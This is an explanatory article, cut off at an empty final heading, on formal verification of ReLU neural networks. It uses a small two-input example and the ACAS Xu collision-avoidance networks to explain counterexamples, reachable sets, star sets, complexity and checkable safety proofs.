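# Building the complete set of counterexample inputs for a neural network that violates a safety property

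## The network, the inputs allowed and the outputs forbidden

Neural network verification uses mathematical proof to establish what a trained neural network can and cannot output. Testing does part of this job by running the network on many inputs and checking the results. But the inputs are usually real numbers, such as distances, speeds or pixel intensities, so there are infinitely many of them. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2020), a survey of the field, points out that nobody can check them all, and that a network that does well on a large sample may still fail on other inputs. A verifier, the program that carries out the proof, works on a whole region of inputs at once. If any input in that region produces a forbidden output, a verifier may return one such input. With more work, some verifiers can return all of them, as a geometric object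 that an engineer can draw, measure or sample from.

### A network small enough to compute by hand

A feed-forward network passes its input through a sequence of layers, with no loops. Each layer multiplies the incoming vector by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of constants (the biases), and then applies a simple function, the activation function, to every number in the result. In symbols, layer i computes

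z_i = σ(W_i z_{i−1} + b_i),

where W_i holds the weights, b_i the biases, and σ is the activation function. The input of the network is z_0 and the output is the last z in the chain. Training sets the weights and biases. Verification starts afterwards, when those numbers no longer change.

The activation function that matters here is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU:

ReLU(z) = max(0, z).

A ReLU leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative number into 0. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), which introduced a verifier of that name, calls the ReLU active in the first case and inactive in the second. Either state is easy to compute with, but when the input may lie anywhere in a region, a ReLU may be active for some inputs and inactive for others, and every later layer has to account for both cases. The paper proves that deciding even simple properties of such networks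 is NP-complete, which means that every known method takes time that grows exponentially with the size of the network in the worst case.

Here is a network with two inputs, x1 and x2, each between −1 and 1:

- h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)
- h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
- y = h1 + h2

It has one hidden layer of two neurons, h1 and h2. All its weights are 1 or −1 and all its biases are 0. The output layer only adds. (A ReLU on the output would change nothing, since neither h1 nor h2 is ever negative.)

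At the point (0.9, 0), x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 both equal 0.9, so both ReLUs are active, h1 = h2 = 0.9 and y = 1.8. At (0.5, 0), h1 = h2 = 0.5 and y = 1. At (0, 0.9), x1 + x2 is still 0.9 but x1 − x2 = −0.9, so the second ReLU is inactive, h2 = 0 and y = 0.9, half the output at (0.9, 0).

### What the network must never do

A safety property consists of a set of allowed inputs and a set of outputs, called the unsafe set, that the network must never produce on those inputs. For the small network, the allowed inputs are the square of points with both coordinates between −1 and 1, and the unsafe set contains every output y ≥ 1.5. This threshold is arbitrary, but in a real controller it might be the largest command that a motor tolerates.

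An allowed input whose output lies in the unsafe set is a counter-input, which much of the literature calls a counterexample or a falsifying input. Unlike (0.5, 0), the point (0.9, 0) is a counter-input, because its output, 1.8, is above the threshold.

Papers define a safety property either by the outputs the network may produce or by those it must not. Liu and colleagues specify the allowed outputs, so the unsafe set is everything else. In *Star-Based Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*, Tran, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2019) likewise write the safety specification as linear constraints on the output and take its negation as the unsafe region. Solvers tend to start from the forbidden outputs instead. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) defines a verification query as a network, an input property and an output property, where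 the output property describes what should *not* happen. If some input satisfies the input property and its output satisfies the output property, the query is SAT (satisfiable) and that input is a counterexample. If no such input exists, the query is UNSAT and the desired property holds.

The organisers of VNN-COMP, the field's annual competition, follow the same convention as the solvers. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) treat each specification as the definition of a counterexample. The specifications are written in a common language, VNN-LIB. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) gives the second version of the language a formal grammar and semantics. A file for the small network would declare two inputs and one output, then make five assertions: lower and upper bounds on each of x1 and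 x2, and y ≥ 1.5.

All five are linear inequalities, which is typical. Liu and colleagues assume that the input set is a polytope, a region defined by a list of linear inequalities, and that the output set is a polytope or the complement of one. Under this definition, the square and the half-line y ≥ 1.5 are both polytopes. Several polytopes side by side can usually approximate a more complicated region.

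### The reachable set and the overlap test

The reachable set is the set of all outputs that the network produces on the allowed inputs. Write f for the network, X for the allowed inputs and U for the unsafe set. The reachable set is then

R = { f(x) : x in X },

and the network is safe exactly when R and U have no point in common. Xiang, Tran and Johnson (2017), in *Reachable Set Computation and Safety Verification for Neural Networks with ReLU Activations*, set up the problem in this form and computed R one layer at a time, as a union of polytopes.

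R and U are both sets of outputs. If they don't overlap, no allowed input leads to a forbidden output, and the property holds. Otherwise, every point in the overlap is a forbidden output that the network produces for some allowed input. Tran and colleagues mention that once a verifier has R, it can test the same R against any number of unsafe sets, whereas Reluplex has to start again for each new property.

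All this assumes that the verifier has R itself. An exact analysis computes exactly R, but it can be slow, so many verifiers compute an over-approximation instead, which is a larger, simpler set guaranteed to contain R. Suppose that a network's outputs fill the interval from 0 to 1, and that outputs of 1.2 or more are unsafe. An over-approximation from 0 to 1.1 proves the property, because it contains all of R and no unsafe values. If it ran from 0 to 1.3 instead, it would prove nothing, because it would include unsafe values. The network never outputs those values, but the overlap alone doesn't show that. An input that the verifier flags because of values the network never outputs is a spurious counterexample.

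Liu and colleagues call a verifier *sound* if it answers "holds" only when the property holds. They call it *complete* if it never answers "unknown" and answers "violated" only when the property fails. A verifier that runs an exact analysis to the end is both sound and complete. One that uses only an over-approximation is sound but not complete.

Definitions of soundness and completeness vary. Katz and colleagues call a procedure sound only if both of its verdicts are correct, and complete if it can always reach a verdict, so their "sound" includes part of what the survey calls completeness. Xiang and colleagues also use the wider sense when they call their results sound for both safe and unsafe conclusions. The choice of definition makes no difference for an exact method.

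A verifier is called "complete" if it always correctly determines whether a property holds, even if it doesn't find every counterexample input. Reluplex, for example, is complete but returns only one counterexample when a property fails.

These definitions also assume exact arithmetic on real numbers. Computers run networks in floating point, rounding at every step, but Roy and colleagues observe that solvers often treat the networks as real-valued. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that although they proved their method sound, their floating-point implementation does not guarantee soundness. For the small network, rounding hardly matters except at points whose output is almost exactly 1.5.

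### The ACAS Xu networks

The field's standard test case is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It uses measurements of its own aircraft (the "ownship") and a nearby intruder to advise the ownship whether to turn. Its developers first stored the advice in a lookup table, which needs more than 2 gigabytes according to Katz and colleagues. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, considered the table too large for current avionics and trained neural networks to approximate it. They also split the table into subtables and trained a small network on each, which reduced the running time to that of a table lookup. The resulting 45 networks fit into less than 3 megabytes.

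The full system depends on seven quantities. The developers restricted two of them to fixed values: the previous advisory (five values) and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation (nine values, from 0 to 100 seconds). Each combination of these values has its own network, which gives 45 networks. Every network takes the other five quantities as inputs: the distance and direction to the intruder, its heading relative to the ownship's, and the speeds of the two aircraft.

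Each network outputs five scores, one for each advisory. "Clear of conflict" means that the ownship can keep its course. The other four advisories are weak (1.5 degrees per second) or strong (3 degrees per second) turns to the left or right. The advisory with the *lowest* score is the best. Each network has 6 hidden layers of 50 ReLUs, 300 in all.

Katz and colleagues wrote ten safety properties for these networks, which were then an early prototype. Earlier certification work on the system had relied on 1.5 million simulated encounters, but Katz and colleagues argued that simulations cannot rule out a faulty advisory between the cases tested. Properties 2 and 3 are good examples of the ten.

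Property 2 requires that "clear of conflict" never be the worst of the five advisories when the intruder is far away and much slower than the ownship. Property 3 requires that "clear of conflict" never be the best advisory when the intruder is straight ahead and coming closer.

| | Property 2 | Property 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to intruder | at least 55,947.691 ft | 1,500 to 1,800 ft |
| Direction of intruder | any | −0.06 to 0.06 radians |
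| Relative heading of intruder | any | at least 3.10 radians |
| Speed of ownship | at least 1,145 ft/s | at least 980 ft/s |
| Speed of intruder | at most 60 ft/s | at least 960 ft/s |
| Unsafe outputs | "clear of conflict" has the highest score | "clear of conflict" has the lowest score |

A relative heading of 3.10 radians is just short of a half turn, so the aircraft in property 3 are flying almost directly at each other. Both unsafe sets are polytopes, each defined by four linear inequalities that compare the score for "clear of conflict" with each of the other four scores.

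Katz and colleagues used Reluplex to prove property 3 on all 42 networks they tested it on, but property 2 failed on 35 of 36 networks. They later judged this behaviour acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory. If that advisory was a turn, the networks may keep favouring a turn even when the intruder is far away. A counter-input shows that a network violates the property as written, but engineers still have to judge whether they wrote the right property.

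A property's number also doesn't reliably identify the condition tested. Tran and colleagues list four networks from the same group of 36 as safe for "property 2", which contradicts the single success reported in the earlier paper. Either the two papers tested different conditions under the same name, or one of the tables contains an error.

The ACAS Xu networks are tiny by 2026 standards. Each has 13,000 weights, counting the connections between its layers, while another benchmark in VNN-COMP 2026 uses an image classifier with 138 million parameters. The competition still includes ACAS Xu, with 186 pairs of network and property and a limit of 116 seconds for each. Ladner and colleagues recall that the original runs took from seconds to days, and that some never finished.

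### From forbidden outputs back to inputs

In the competition, a tool earns ten points for one valid counterexample, the same as for a proof that none exists, and it doesn't have to find any more counterexamples. But someone who has to repair a network, or keep it out of situations where it fails, needs to know the full range of inputs that violate the property.

The overlap of R and U contains only outputs, so it does not show which inputs violate the property. One cannot simply run the network backwards to find those inputs, because different inputs may share an output. In the small network, (0.9, 0.3) gives h1 = 1.2 and h2 = 0.6, so y = 1.8, the same output as at (0.9, 0).

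The object to compute is the complete counter-input set,

C = { x in X : f(x) in U },

which mathematicians call the preimage of U within X. It has to contain every allowed input that leads to a forbidden output, and no other input. For the small network, the task is to find exactly which points of the square give y ≥ 1.5.

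## What a falsifying input proves and what a proof of safety needs

Anyone who only wants to know whether the small network is safe can stop after finding the counter-input (0.9, 0), which shows that it is not. One run of the network is enough to check the point, whether it came from a verifier, a lucky guess or a faulty program.

A network is unsafe if f(x) is in U for at least one x in X. Proving it safe requires showing that f(x) is outside U for every x in X, which no list of safe points can do, however long.

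A counter-input can also expose a faulty verifier. Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, give an example network for which any positive output is unsafe. Its output at (0.4, −0.6) is 22.1, so, as they point out, a sound verifier would not report that the network is safe. Running the network on a single input cannot confirm a "safe" verdict.

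### What a clean sample leaves open

Suppose that a tester draws inputs uniformly at random, and that a fraction p of the allowed inputs are counter-inputs. The chance that n draws all miss them is (1 − p)^n. To bring that chance down to 5%, the tester needs

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

draws. If one input in a million is bad, it takes about 3.0 million draws to have a 95% chance of hitting one. Even if the 1.5 million simulated encounters for ACAS Xu had been uniform draws from the input set, they would have missed a one-in-a-million fault with a probability of 22%.

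The formula also implies that after n random draws without a counterexample, the tester can be 95% confident that less than about 3/n of the input set violates the property. This bound never reaches zero. It is also a poor guide to how often the system will encounter a violating input in use, because most of a controller's inputs may come from a small part of the set.

Changing the small network's threshold illustrates this. With the unsafe set y ≥ 1.999996, counter-inputs make up almost exactly one millionth of the square's area. With y ≥ 2, the network is still unsafe, but the only counter-inputs are the points on the square's right-hand edge, where x1 = 1. An edge has no area, so the probability that random testing finds one of these points is zero, however long the testing continues.

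Random simulation can't find a counter-input efficiently in every network, because the number of draws needed grows without limit as the set of counter-inputs shrinks. In 2019, Tran and colleagues took a more optimistic view, remarking in passing that finding a single counter-input "can be done efficiently using only random simulations". That is plausible for their example, an ACAS Xu network whose reachable set consisted of 421 pieces, 60 of which reached the unsafe set. The pieces differ in size, so 60 in 421 isn't the chance that a random input is a counter-input, but a failure this widespread is probably easy to find. Random simulation also works for the small network with its original threshold, where two dozen random points will nearly always include a counter-input.

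Random search can easily miss rare counter-inputs. *NNV* (Tran, Yang and colleagues, 2020) describes the group's own verifier, which tries 1,000 random inputs when an over-approximation fails to settle a property and returns "unknown" if none of them is a counter-input. A thousand draws have a 95% chance of finding a counter-input only if at least 0.3% of the inputs are counter-inputs. If only one input in a million is, the chance falls to 0.1%.

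### Following the gradient

The usual alternative to random sampling is to guide the search with the network's slope. This requires a single number that rises as the output approaches the unsafe set. For the small network, that number can be y. For property 3 of ACAS Xu, it can be the lowest of the other four scores minus the score for "clear of conflict", which is positive exactly when "clear of conflict" has the lowest score.

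The search keeps the weights fixed and computes how the chosen number changes with the inputs, whereas training computes how an error changes with the weights. This gradient points in the direction of steepest increase. The search steps in that direction, moves the point back to the nearest allowed input if the step went outside the allowed region, and repeats. Most papers call this method projected gradient descent (PGD) because they minimise a loss instead of maximising a score.

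At (0.5, 0), both ReLUs of the small network are active and y = 2·x1, so the gradient is (2, 0). With a step size of 0.1, the search moves to (0.7, 0) and then to (0.9, 0), which is a counter-input. The third step overshoots to (1.1, 0), so the search moves the point back to (1, 0), where y = 2. This point lies on the edge that random sampling would never hit.

At (−0.5, 0), however, both ReLUs are inactive. The output is 0 there and at every nearby point, so the gradient is zero and the search doesn't move. The same happens from any starting point in the left-hand quarter of the square, where x1 is below −|x2|. Searches therefore restart from several random points, which solves the problem here. In a larger network, a search can also stop at a local maximum that is below the threshold.

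Gradient search usually needs far fewer runs of the network than random sampling, but its failure to find a counterexample proves just as little. The network may be safe, or every starting point may have led to a local optimum that doesn't violate the property.

### What the complete set adds to a witness

Suppose an engineer finds the counter-input (0.9, 0) and tests nearby inputs. At (0.8, 0) the output is 1.6, which is unsafe, and at (0.7, 0) it is 1.4, which is safe. If the engineer then blocks all inputs with x1 above 0.75, the block will miss the unsafe input (0.6, 0.95), where the output is 1.55.

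The complete counter-input set C would have prevented this mistake, because it shows where all the failures are. The volume of C divided by the volume of X also gives the fraction p, which a sampler can only bound, although exact volumes are #P-hard to compute in general. If the engineer blocks C, every allowed input that remains is proven safe, because C contains every counter-input.

If the complete set C is empty, the network is safe on all of X. Tran and colleagues state in a theorem in their 2019 paper that the network is safe if and only if every piece of the counter-input set is empty. A search that finds no counterexamples doesn't prove safety, because it isn't guaranteed to find every counterexample.

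The drawback of computing C is that the method has to account for every allowed input, whether or not the network is safe. Unlike Reluplex, it can't stop at the first failure.

### Why "safe" is the harder verdict

In 2017, Katz and colleagues classified the problem of deciding whether a counter-input exists as NP-complete. This means that the problem is in NP, so every "yes" answer has a certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time. It also means that the problem is NP-hard, or at least as difficult as every other problem in NP.

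A counter-input can serve as a certificate that a network is unsafe, since one run of the network checks it, but only if it has few enough digits to write down. Inputs are real numbers, and Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, pointed out that Katz and colleagues had not shown that every unsafe network has such a counter-input. Sälzer and Lange closed this gap with a different certificate, a list that records whether each ReLU is active or inactive. Once the list fixes those states, the network, the allowed inputs and the unsafe set together become a system of linear inequalities, and a computer can decide in polynomial time whether the system has a solution. By a standard result on linear programs, any such system with a solution has one of polynomial length, so every unsafe network does have a short counter-input.

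The proof of NP-hardness translates a famous logic puzzle, 3SAT, into a network. A 3SAT formula is a list of clauses, each of which requires at least one of three statements to be true, and the question is whether some assignment of true and false satisfies all the clauses. In the network, inputs of 1 and 0 represent true and false. Each clause becomes a small circuit

or(x1, x2, x3) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2 − x3),

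which gives 1 if any of its inputs is 1 and gives 0 if all three are 0. The network adds up the clauses. If there are n of them, and the unsafe set contains only the output n, then a counter-input is a solution to the puzzle.

But the inputs may also be fractions. With all three inputs at 0.4, the circuit gives 1 although none of the statements is true. The original proof didn't fully exclude such cases, according to Sälzer and Lange, who give a repair and credit Katz and colleagues with another in a later version of their paper. One building block is the function ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x + ε − 1), where ε is a small constant. For x between 0 and 1, it equals ε only at 0 and 1, so requiring it to equal ε rules out everything in between.

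Sälzer and Lange prove that the problem remains NP-hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output, and also when the weights and biases take only three values (one negative, one positive and zero). The small network fits both descriptions, and the problem is easy for it only because its two ReLUs have at most four combinations of active and inactive states. An ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs and up to 2^300 combinations, a number with 91 digits.

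For safe networks, unlike unsafe ones, nobody knows a certificate that is always short. Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022) point out in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* that a method for producing polynomial-size proofs for every safe network would prove that NP = coNP. Whether the two are equal is a major open question, and most complexity theorists expect that they are not. Many safe networks still have short proofs, but no one can promise one in advance.

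Running times show the same asymmetry. In the experiments that Tran and colleagues published in 2020, three of the 45 ACAS Xu networks violate property 3. Reluplex took 1 to 3 seconds to find a counter-input for each of the three, but 19 to 6,156 seconds to prove each of the other 42 safe. This is partly because the three networks were easier to analyze. NNV's exact analysis, which computes the whole reachable set whether or not the network is safe, finished each of them in under 2.8 seconds. But it finished eight of the safe networks just as fast, and Reluplex took 19 to 83 seconds on those eight.

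### Proofs of safety that a program can check

Verifiers are complicated programs with bugs and rounding errors, so accepting a "safe" result without a proof requires a good deal of trust. In 2022, Isac and colleagues extended Marabou, a verifier from the same research line as Reluplex, to produce a proof that a much simpler program can check. As far as they knew, no neural network verifier had done this before.

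The small network, for example, is safe when the unsafe set is y ≥ 2.1, because its output never exceeds 2. The proof is a tree that splits the problem by the states of the ReLUs. It also uses the lemma that h2 is at most 2, which holds because x1 − x2 is at most 2. In every branch, adding up some of the network's equations gives an equation that can't hold if y is 2.1 or more.

| Branch | Equations to add up | Sum | Largest possible left side |
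|---|---|---|---|
| h1 inactive | h1 + h2 − y = 0 | h1 + h2 − y = 0 | 0 + 2 − 2.1 = −0.1 |
| h1 active, h2 inactive | h1 + h2 − y = 0; x1 + x2 − h1 = 0 | x1 + x2 + h2 − y = 0 | 1 + 1 + 0 − 2.1 = −0.1 |
| both active | h1 + h2 − y = 0; x1 + x2 − h1 = 0; x1 − x2 − h2 = 0 | 2·x1 − y = 0 | 2 − 2.1 = −0.1 |

The left side has to equal 0 but can't exceed −0.1, so no input in that branch is a counterexample. The three branches cover the whole square, which completes the proof.

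For each branch, the verifier only has to record the number by which to multiply each equation before adding them. (Here, it is 1 for the equations in the table and 0 for the rest.) This list of numbers is called a Farkas vector, after Farkas' lemma, which guarantees that such a list exists whenever a system of linear constraints has no solution. *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023) describes how Marabou builds the proof tree during the search. Every split in the search creates the same split in the proof, and each lemma comes with its own vector.

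The checker first confirms that the root of the tree matches the original query. Then, at each split, it confirms that the branches are the two states of one ReLU, and at each lemma, that the step follows one of a fixed list of rules. At the end of each branch, it carries out the addition and confirms that the result is negative. All of this takes only elementary arithmetic, with no division. The check doesn't depend on how, or how well, the verifier chose its splits.

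Isac and colleagues tested the method on 180 ACAS Xu queries, of which Marabou reported 113 as safe. The proofs had more than 1.46 million final branches, and the checker rejected 77 of them, spread over 16 queries, probably because of rounding. cvc5, a general-purpose solver with more reliable arithmetic, then proved each of those 77 branches in under 20 seconds, so Marabou's verdicts were right even though some of its proofs were faulty.

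Writing the proofs added 5.7% to the running time on average. This understates the slowdown, because the researchers had to switch off the bound-tightening techniques in Marabou that could not yet produce proofs. The proofs also left out preprocessing, which Marabou does before it starts recording. *Marabou 2.0*, a 2024 description of the tool, says that proof production still works with only some of the tool's features.

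The larger problem is the size of the proof. The tree may grow exponentially with the number of neurons, as *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* notes, and the proof also accumulates lemmas. Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) found in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* that a safety proof for an ACAS Xu network contained 302,021 vectors on average. Marabou ran out of its 16 gigabytes of memory on 57 of 180 queries.

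Many of those vectors belong to lemmas that the proof never uses. In the small network, a verifier would probably also have derived that h1 is at most 2, but none of the three contradictions depends on this. The 2025 method traces each contradiction back to the lemmas it depends on and deletes the others. It also deletes a lemma if the contradiction still holds without it. The average ACAS Xu proof shrank to 52,890 vectors, and the time to check it fell from 66 seconds to 8, while verification took about 11% longer. With this method, only 11 queries ran out of memory, although 21 others hit the five-hour time limit.

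Checking a proof can take longer than producing the verification result. Isac and colleagues report that, on a set of image classifiers with seven layers of 250 ReLUs each, verifying a safe query took 1,278 seconds on average and checking its proof took 1,633. Deleting lemmas cut the checking time to 266 seconds. These networks are still modest, and the researchers included every competition benchmark on which the proof-producing Marabou scaled reasonably well. Proofs may eventually help with the search as well. *PICID* (2025) uses them to derive new constraints that keep the solver away from cases it has already ruled out.

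The proof checker could itself be wrong. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) presents a checker for Marabou's proof trees written in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in theorem prover. Imandra has verified, as a theorem, the rule that a negative sum rules out a branch. Users therefore have to trust much less than they would with a full verifier.

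### SAT means that something is wrong

Solvers usually print "SAT" for "unsafe" and "UNSAT" for "safe", and Shmuel and Katz still define the labels this way in 2026. Readers can easily reverse the labels because "satisfied" sounds positive and may seem to refer to the property instead of the query.

In 2020, Tran and colleagues swapped the meanings of SAT and UNSAT in a comparison of several verifiers on property 3. They wrote that SAT denotes safe networks and UNSAT unsafe ones, and their table lists 3 networks as SAT and 42 as UNSAT. Under that definition, the table would mean that 42 of the 45 networks can advise "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead and coming closer.

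The rest of the paper shows that its explanation reverses the meanings of SAT and UNSAT. According to the text, NNV's approximate analysis proved 29 networks safe, which matches its 29 UNSAT verdicts. The three methods that rely on over-approximation have no SAT verdicts, which is consistent with SAT meaning "unsafe", because an over-approximation alone can prove safety but never a violation. The usual reading also agrees with the earlier result of Katz and colleagues, who proved property 3 for all 42 networks they tested. Three networks therefore violate the property, and 42 satisfy it.

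## Computing exact output sets that keep track of their inputs

The point (0.9, 0) is only one counter-input of the small network. To find the rest, a verifier passes the whole square of allowed inputs through the network one layer at a time to compute the reachable set. It must also record which inputs lead to which outputs.

### Star sets

Tran and colleagues keep this record with star sets. A star set ⟨c, V, P⟩ has a centre c, a list V of basis vectors v1, …, vm, and a predicate P, which is a list of linear inequalities. It contains every point

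x = c + α1·v1 + … + αm·vm

whose coefficients α1, …, αm satisfy P. If no coefficients satisfy P, the star set is empty.

Any bounded polytope can be written in this form by taking the origin as the centre, the coordinate directions as the basis vectors, and the polytope's own inequalities as the predicate. For the square, this gives c = (0, 0), v1 = (1, 0), v2 = (0, 1) and the predicate −1 ≤ α1 ≤ 1, −1 ≤ α2 ≤ 1. Here the coefficients α1 and α2 are the inputs x1 and x2.

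Two operations on star sets are enough for the whole computation. One is the affine map Wx + b, which every layer applies before its activation function. Substituting the definition of x gives

W(c + α1·v1 + … + αm·vm) + b = (Wc + b) + α1·(Wv1) + … + αm·(Wvm).

The result is a star set with centre Wc + b and basis vectors Wv1, …, Wvm. It keeps the same coefficients, so P doesn't change. In the small network, the first layer turns v1 into (1, 1) and v2 into (1, −1), and the square becomes a diamond with corners at (2, 0), (0, 2), (−2, 0) and (0, −2). The inputs to the two ReLUs are z1 = α1 + α2 and z2 = α1 − α2.

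The other operation cuts a star set with a half-space, which means keeping only the points with H·x ≤ g for some vector H and number g. The same substitution turns this condition into

α1·(H·v1) + … + αm·(H·vm) ≤ g − H·c.

This is a linear inequality in the coefficients, so the verifier adds it to P and leaves c and V unchanged. For example, to keep only the points with z1 ≤ 0, it adds α1 + α2 ≤ 0.

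### The ReLU step

After the affine map, the verifier applies the ReLUs one coordinate at a time. For each coordinate, it first computes the lowest and highest values over the star set. It finds each value by solving a linear program, which minimises or maximises a linear expression under linear constraints.

If the coordinate's lowest value is 0 or more, the ReLU changes nothing. If its highest value is 0 or less, the ReLU outputs 0, so the verifier sets that entry to 0 in the centre and in every basis vector. The verifier cuts the star set in two at z = 0 only when the coordinate takes both signs. It then leaves the positive part unchanged and sets the coordinate to 0 in the negative part.

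In the small network, z1 runs from −2 to 2, so the verifier has to split the set. In the part where z1 is negative, the basis vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) become (0, 1) and (0, −1). In both parts z2 still runs from −2 to 2, so the verifier splits each part again, making four pieces. A smaller input set might need no splits. If x1 lay between 0.5 and 1 and x2 between −0.2 and 0.2, both z1 and z2 would be at least 0.3, and the network would have the single formula y = 2·x1.

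A verifier can often avoid solving linear programs, which take time. *Verifying Binary Neural Networks on Continuous Input Space using Star Reachability* (Ivashchenko, Choi and colleagues, 2023) first estimates the range from the smallest and largest value of each coefficient, ignoring all other constraints in P. If the estimate fixes the sign, the verifier doesn't need the exact range. But the estimate can be much too wide. In the piece where both ReLUs are active, y = 2·α1, and the original bounds on α1 give a range from −2 to 2. A linear program, which also uses the two constraints from the splits, gives the true range from 0 to 2.

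The output layer adds h1 and h2, which is one more affine map. The four pieces are then as follows.

| State of the ReLUs | Part of the square | Constraints added to P | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| both active | right-hand quarter | α1 + α2 ≥ 0, α1 − α2 ≥ 0 | y = 2·x1 |
| h1 active, h2 inactive | top quarter | α1 + α2 ≥ 0, α1 − α2 ≤ 0 | y = x1 + x2 |
| h1 inactive, h2 active | bottom quarter | α1 + α2 ≤ 0, α1 − α2 ≥ 0 | y = x1 − x2 |
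| both inactive | left-hand quarter | α1 + α2 ≤ 0, α1 − α2 ≤ 0 | y = 0 |

The quarters are triangles that meet at the centre of the square. Neighbouring formulas agree on the diagonals between them, so each diagonal can belong to two pieces without contradiction. For example, 2·x1 and x1 + x2 both equal 1 at (0.5, 0.5).

Each triangle is a linear region, a part of the input set on which every ReLU keeps one state, so that the network is an affine function there. (Some papers define a linear region as the largest convex part on which the network is linear. The two definitions differ only when neighbouring pieces happen to have the same formula.)

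### Why the inputs don't get lost

None of these steps redefines the coefficients. Affine maps and setting a coordinate to 0 change c and V, while a cut only adds a constraint to P, so α1 and α2 still represent x1 and x2 at the end of the network. The predicate of an output piece, combined with the centre and basis vectors of the original square, therefore describes exactly the inputs that produced that piece. Ivashchenko and colleagues' proof that the method finds every counterexample depends on this fact, as does the rest of the construction.

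The left-hand triangle is the extreme case because all its inputs give the output 0. The basis vectors of the output star set are all zero, so the set is a single point, but its predicate still describes the whole triangle.

The outputs of the four pieces overlap heavily. Their union is the reachable set R, the interval from 0 to 2, and the right-hand triangle alone produces all of it. The other three pieces aren't needed to compute R, but discarding them would lose the unsafe input (0.6, 0.95), which lies in the top triangle. The verifier therefore has to keep all the pieces until it has compared each one with the unsafe set.

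### The same record as a matrix and a vector

Yang, Tran and colleagues (2020), in *Reachability Analysis for Feed-Forward Neural Networks using Face Lattices*, track the inputs more directly by storing each piece as a transformation tuple ⟨Q, M, d⟩, where Q is a polytope of inputs, M is a matrix and d is a vector. The piece's outputs are the points Mx + d for all x in Q.

At the start, Q is the whole input set, M is the identity matrix and d is zero. A layer with weights W and biases b replaces M by WM and d by Wd + b. To apply a ReLU, the verifier takes the boundary where its coordinate is zero and translates it back into the input space. If the boundary is a·z + k = 0, substituting z = Mx + d gives

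(aM)·x + (a·d + k) = 0,

which is a boundary for x. The verifier cuts Q along it and, in the negative part, sets the matching row of M and entry of d to 0.

For the small network, the first layer gives M the rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), so the boundary z1 = 0 is the diagonal x1 + x2 = 0 of the square. In the part where z1 is negative, the first row of M becomes (0, 0).

These are the same numbers as before. V always equals M and c always equals d because the square's star set has the origin as its centre and the coordinate directions as its basis vectors. With another centre or other basis vectors, the coefficients would no longer be the inputs themselves, but a fixed affine map would still convert one into the other. The practical difference between the two methods is that Tran and colleagues store the input polytope's inequalities, while Yang and colleagues store its corners and faces.

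### Checking corners instead of solving linear programs

A verifier that stores a polytope's vertices (its corners) doesn't need a linear program to check whether a boundary cuts the polytope. It evaluates the boundary's formula at each vertex, and the boundary cuts the polytope if some values are positive and others are negative.

At the four corners of the square, x1 + x2 takes the values 2, 0, 0 and −2, so the diagonal x1 + x2 = 0 splits the square. The positive half is a triangle with vertices (1, 1), (1, −1) and (−1, 1), where x1 − x2 takes the values 0, 2 and −2, so the line x1 − x2 = 0 splits this half too. That line crosses the edge between (1, −1) and (−1, 1) and creates a new vertex at (0, 0).

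The hard part is finding the new vertices and working out which edges connect them. The polytope method that Xiang and colleagues published in 2017 converted back and forth between a list of inequalities and a list of vertices, which takes a lot of computation in both directions. Yang and colleagues avoid these conversions with a face lattice, a catalogue of all the polytope's faces, from vertices and edges up to facets (its outermost sides), that also records which faces contain which. A tetrahedron has 14 such faces: four vertices, six edges and four triangular sides. When a boundary cuts an edge, it also cuts every larger face that contains the edge. Each face it cuts gains a new face one dimension lower, and the new faces contain one another in the same way as the faces they were cut from, so the verifier only has to update the catalogue. Affine maps only move the vertices, so they don't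 change the catalogue.

A later paper, *Neural Network Repair with Reachability Analysis* (2021), uses a more compact record, the facet-vertex incidence matrix. It has a row for each facet and a column for each vertex, with a 1 where the facet contains the vertex and a 0 elsewhere. All the other faces can be recovered from this matrix. For example, two vertices share an edge if no third vertex lies on all the facets that contain both. For a five-dimensional box, the shape of the ACAS Xu input sets, the matrix has 10 rows and 32 columns, while the face lattice has 243 entries, counting the box itself.

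Vertices are a poor way to represent sets when the network has many inputs. A box with n inputs needs only 2n inequalities but has 2^n vertices. For an image of 28 × 28 pixels, that means 1,568 inequalities but 2^784 vertices, or about 10^236. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the face lattice becomes complicated in high dimensions. The width of the hidden layers matters less because all the cutting takes place in the input space.

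Storing only the vertices, with no record of faces, makes the optimisation problems necessary again. *Vertex-based reachability analysis for verifying ReLU deep neural networks* (Zago, Camponogara and Antonelo, 2023) has to solve one for every pair of vertices in each layer to find which pairs share an edge. The method adds the points where edges cross the ReLU boundaries, plus the origin if it lies inside the set, and sorts all the points by the signs of their coordinates.

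This procedure works in their two-dimensional example, but as printed it appears to miss vertices in three dimensions. For example, in a cube with all coordinates between −1 and 1, the part with no negative coordinates is a smaller cube with a corner at (1, 0, 0). That point is in the middle of a face of the large cube, not on an edge, so the procedure never adds it. The resulting sets would be too small and could leave out a violation. Yang and colleagues avoid this problem by cutting along one boundary at a time. The first cut creates an edge through (1, 0, 0), and the second crosses that edge at the point. Zago and colleagues report faster results on ACAS Xu than earlier methods, but if their program follows the printed steps, it may not be exact. Their algorithm also returns only output sets, with no link to the inputs.

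### How many pieces there are

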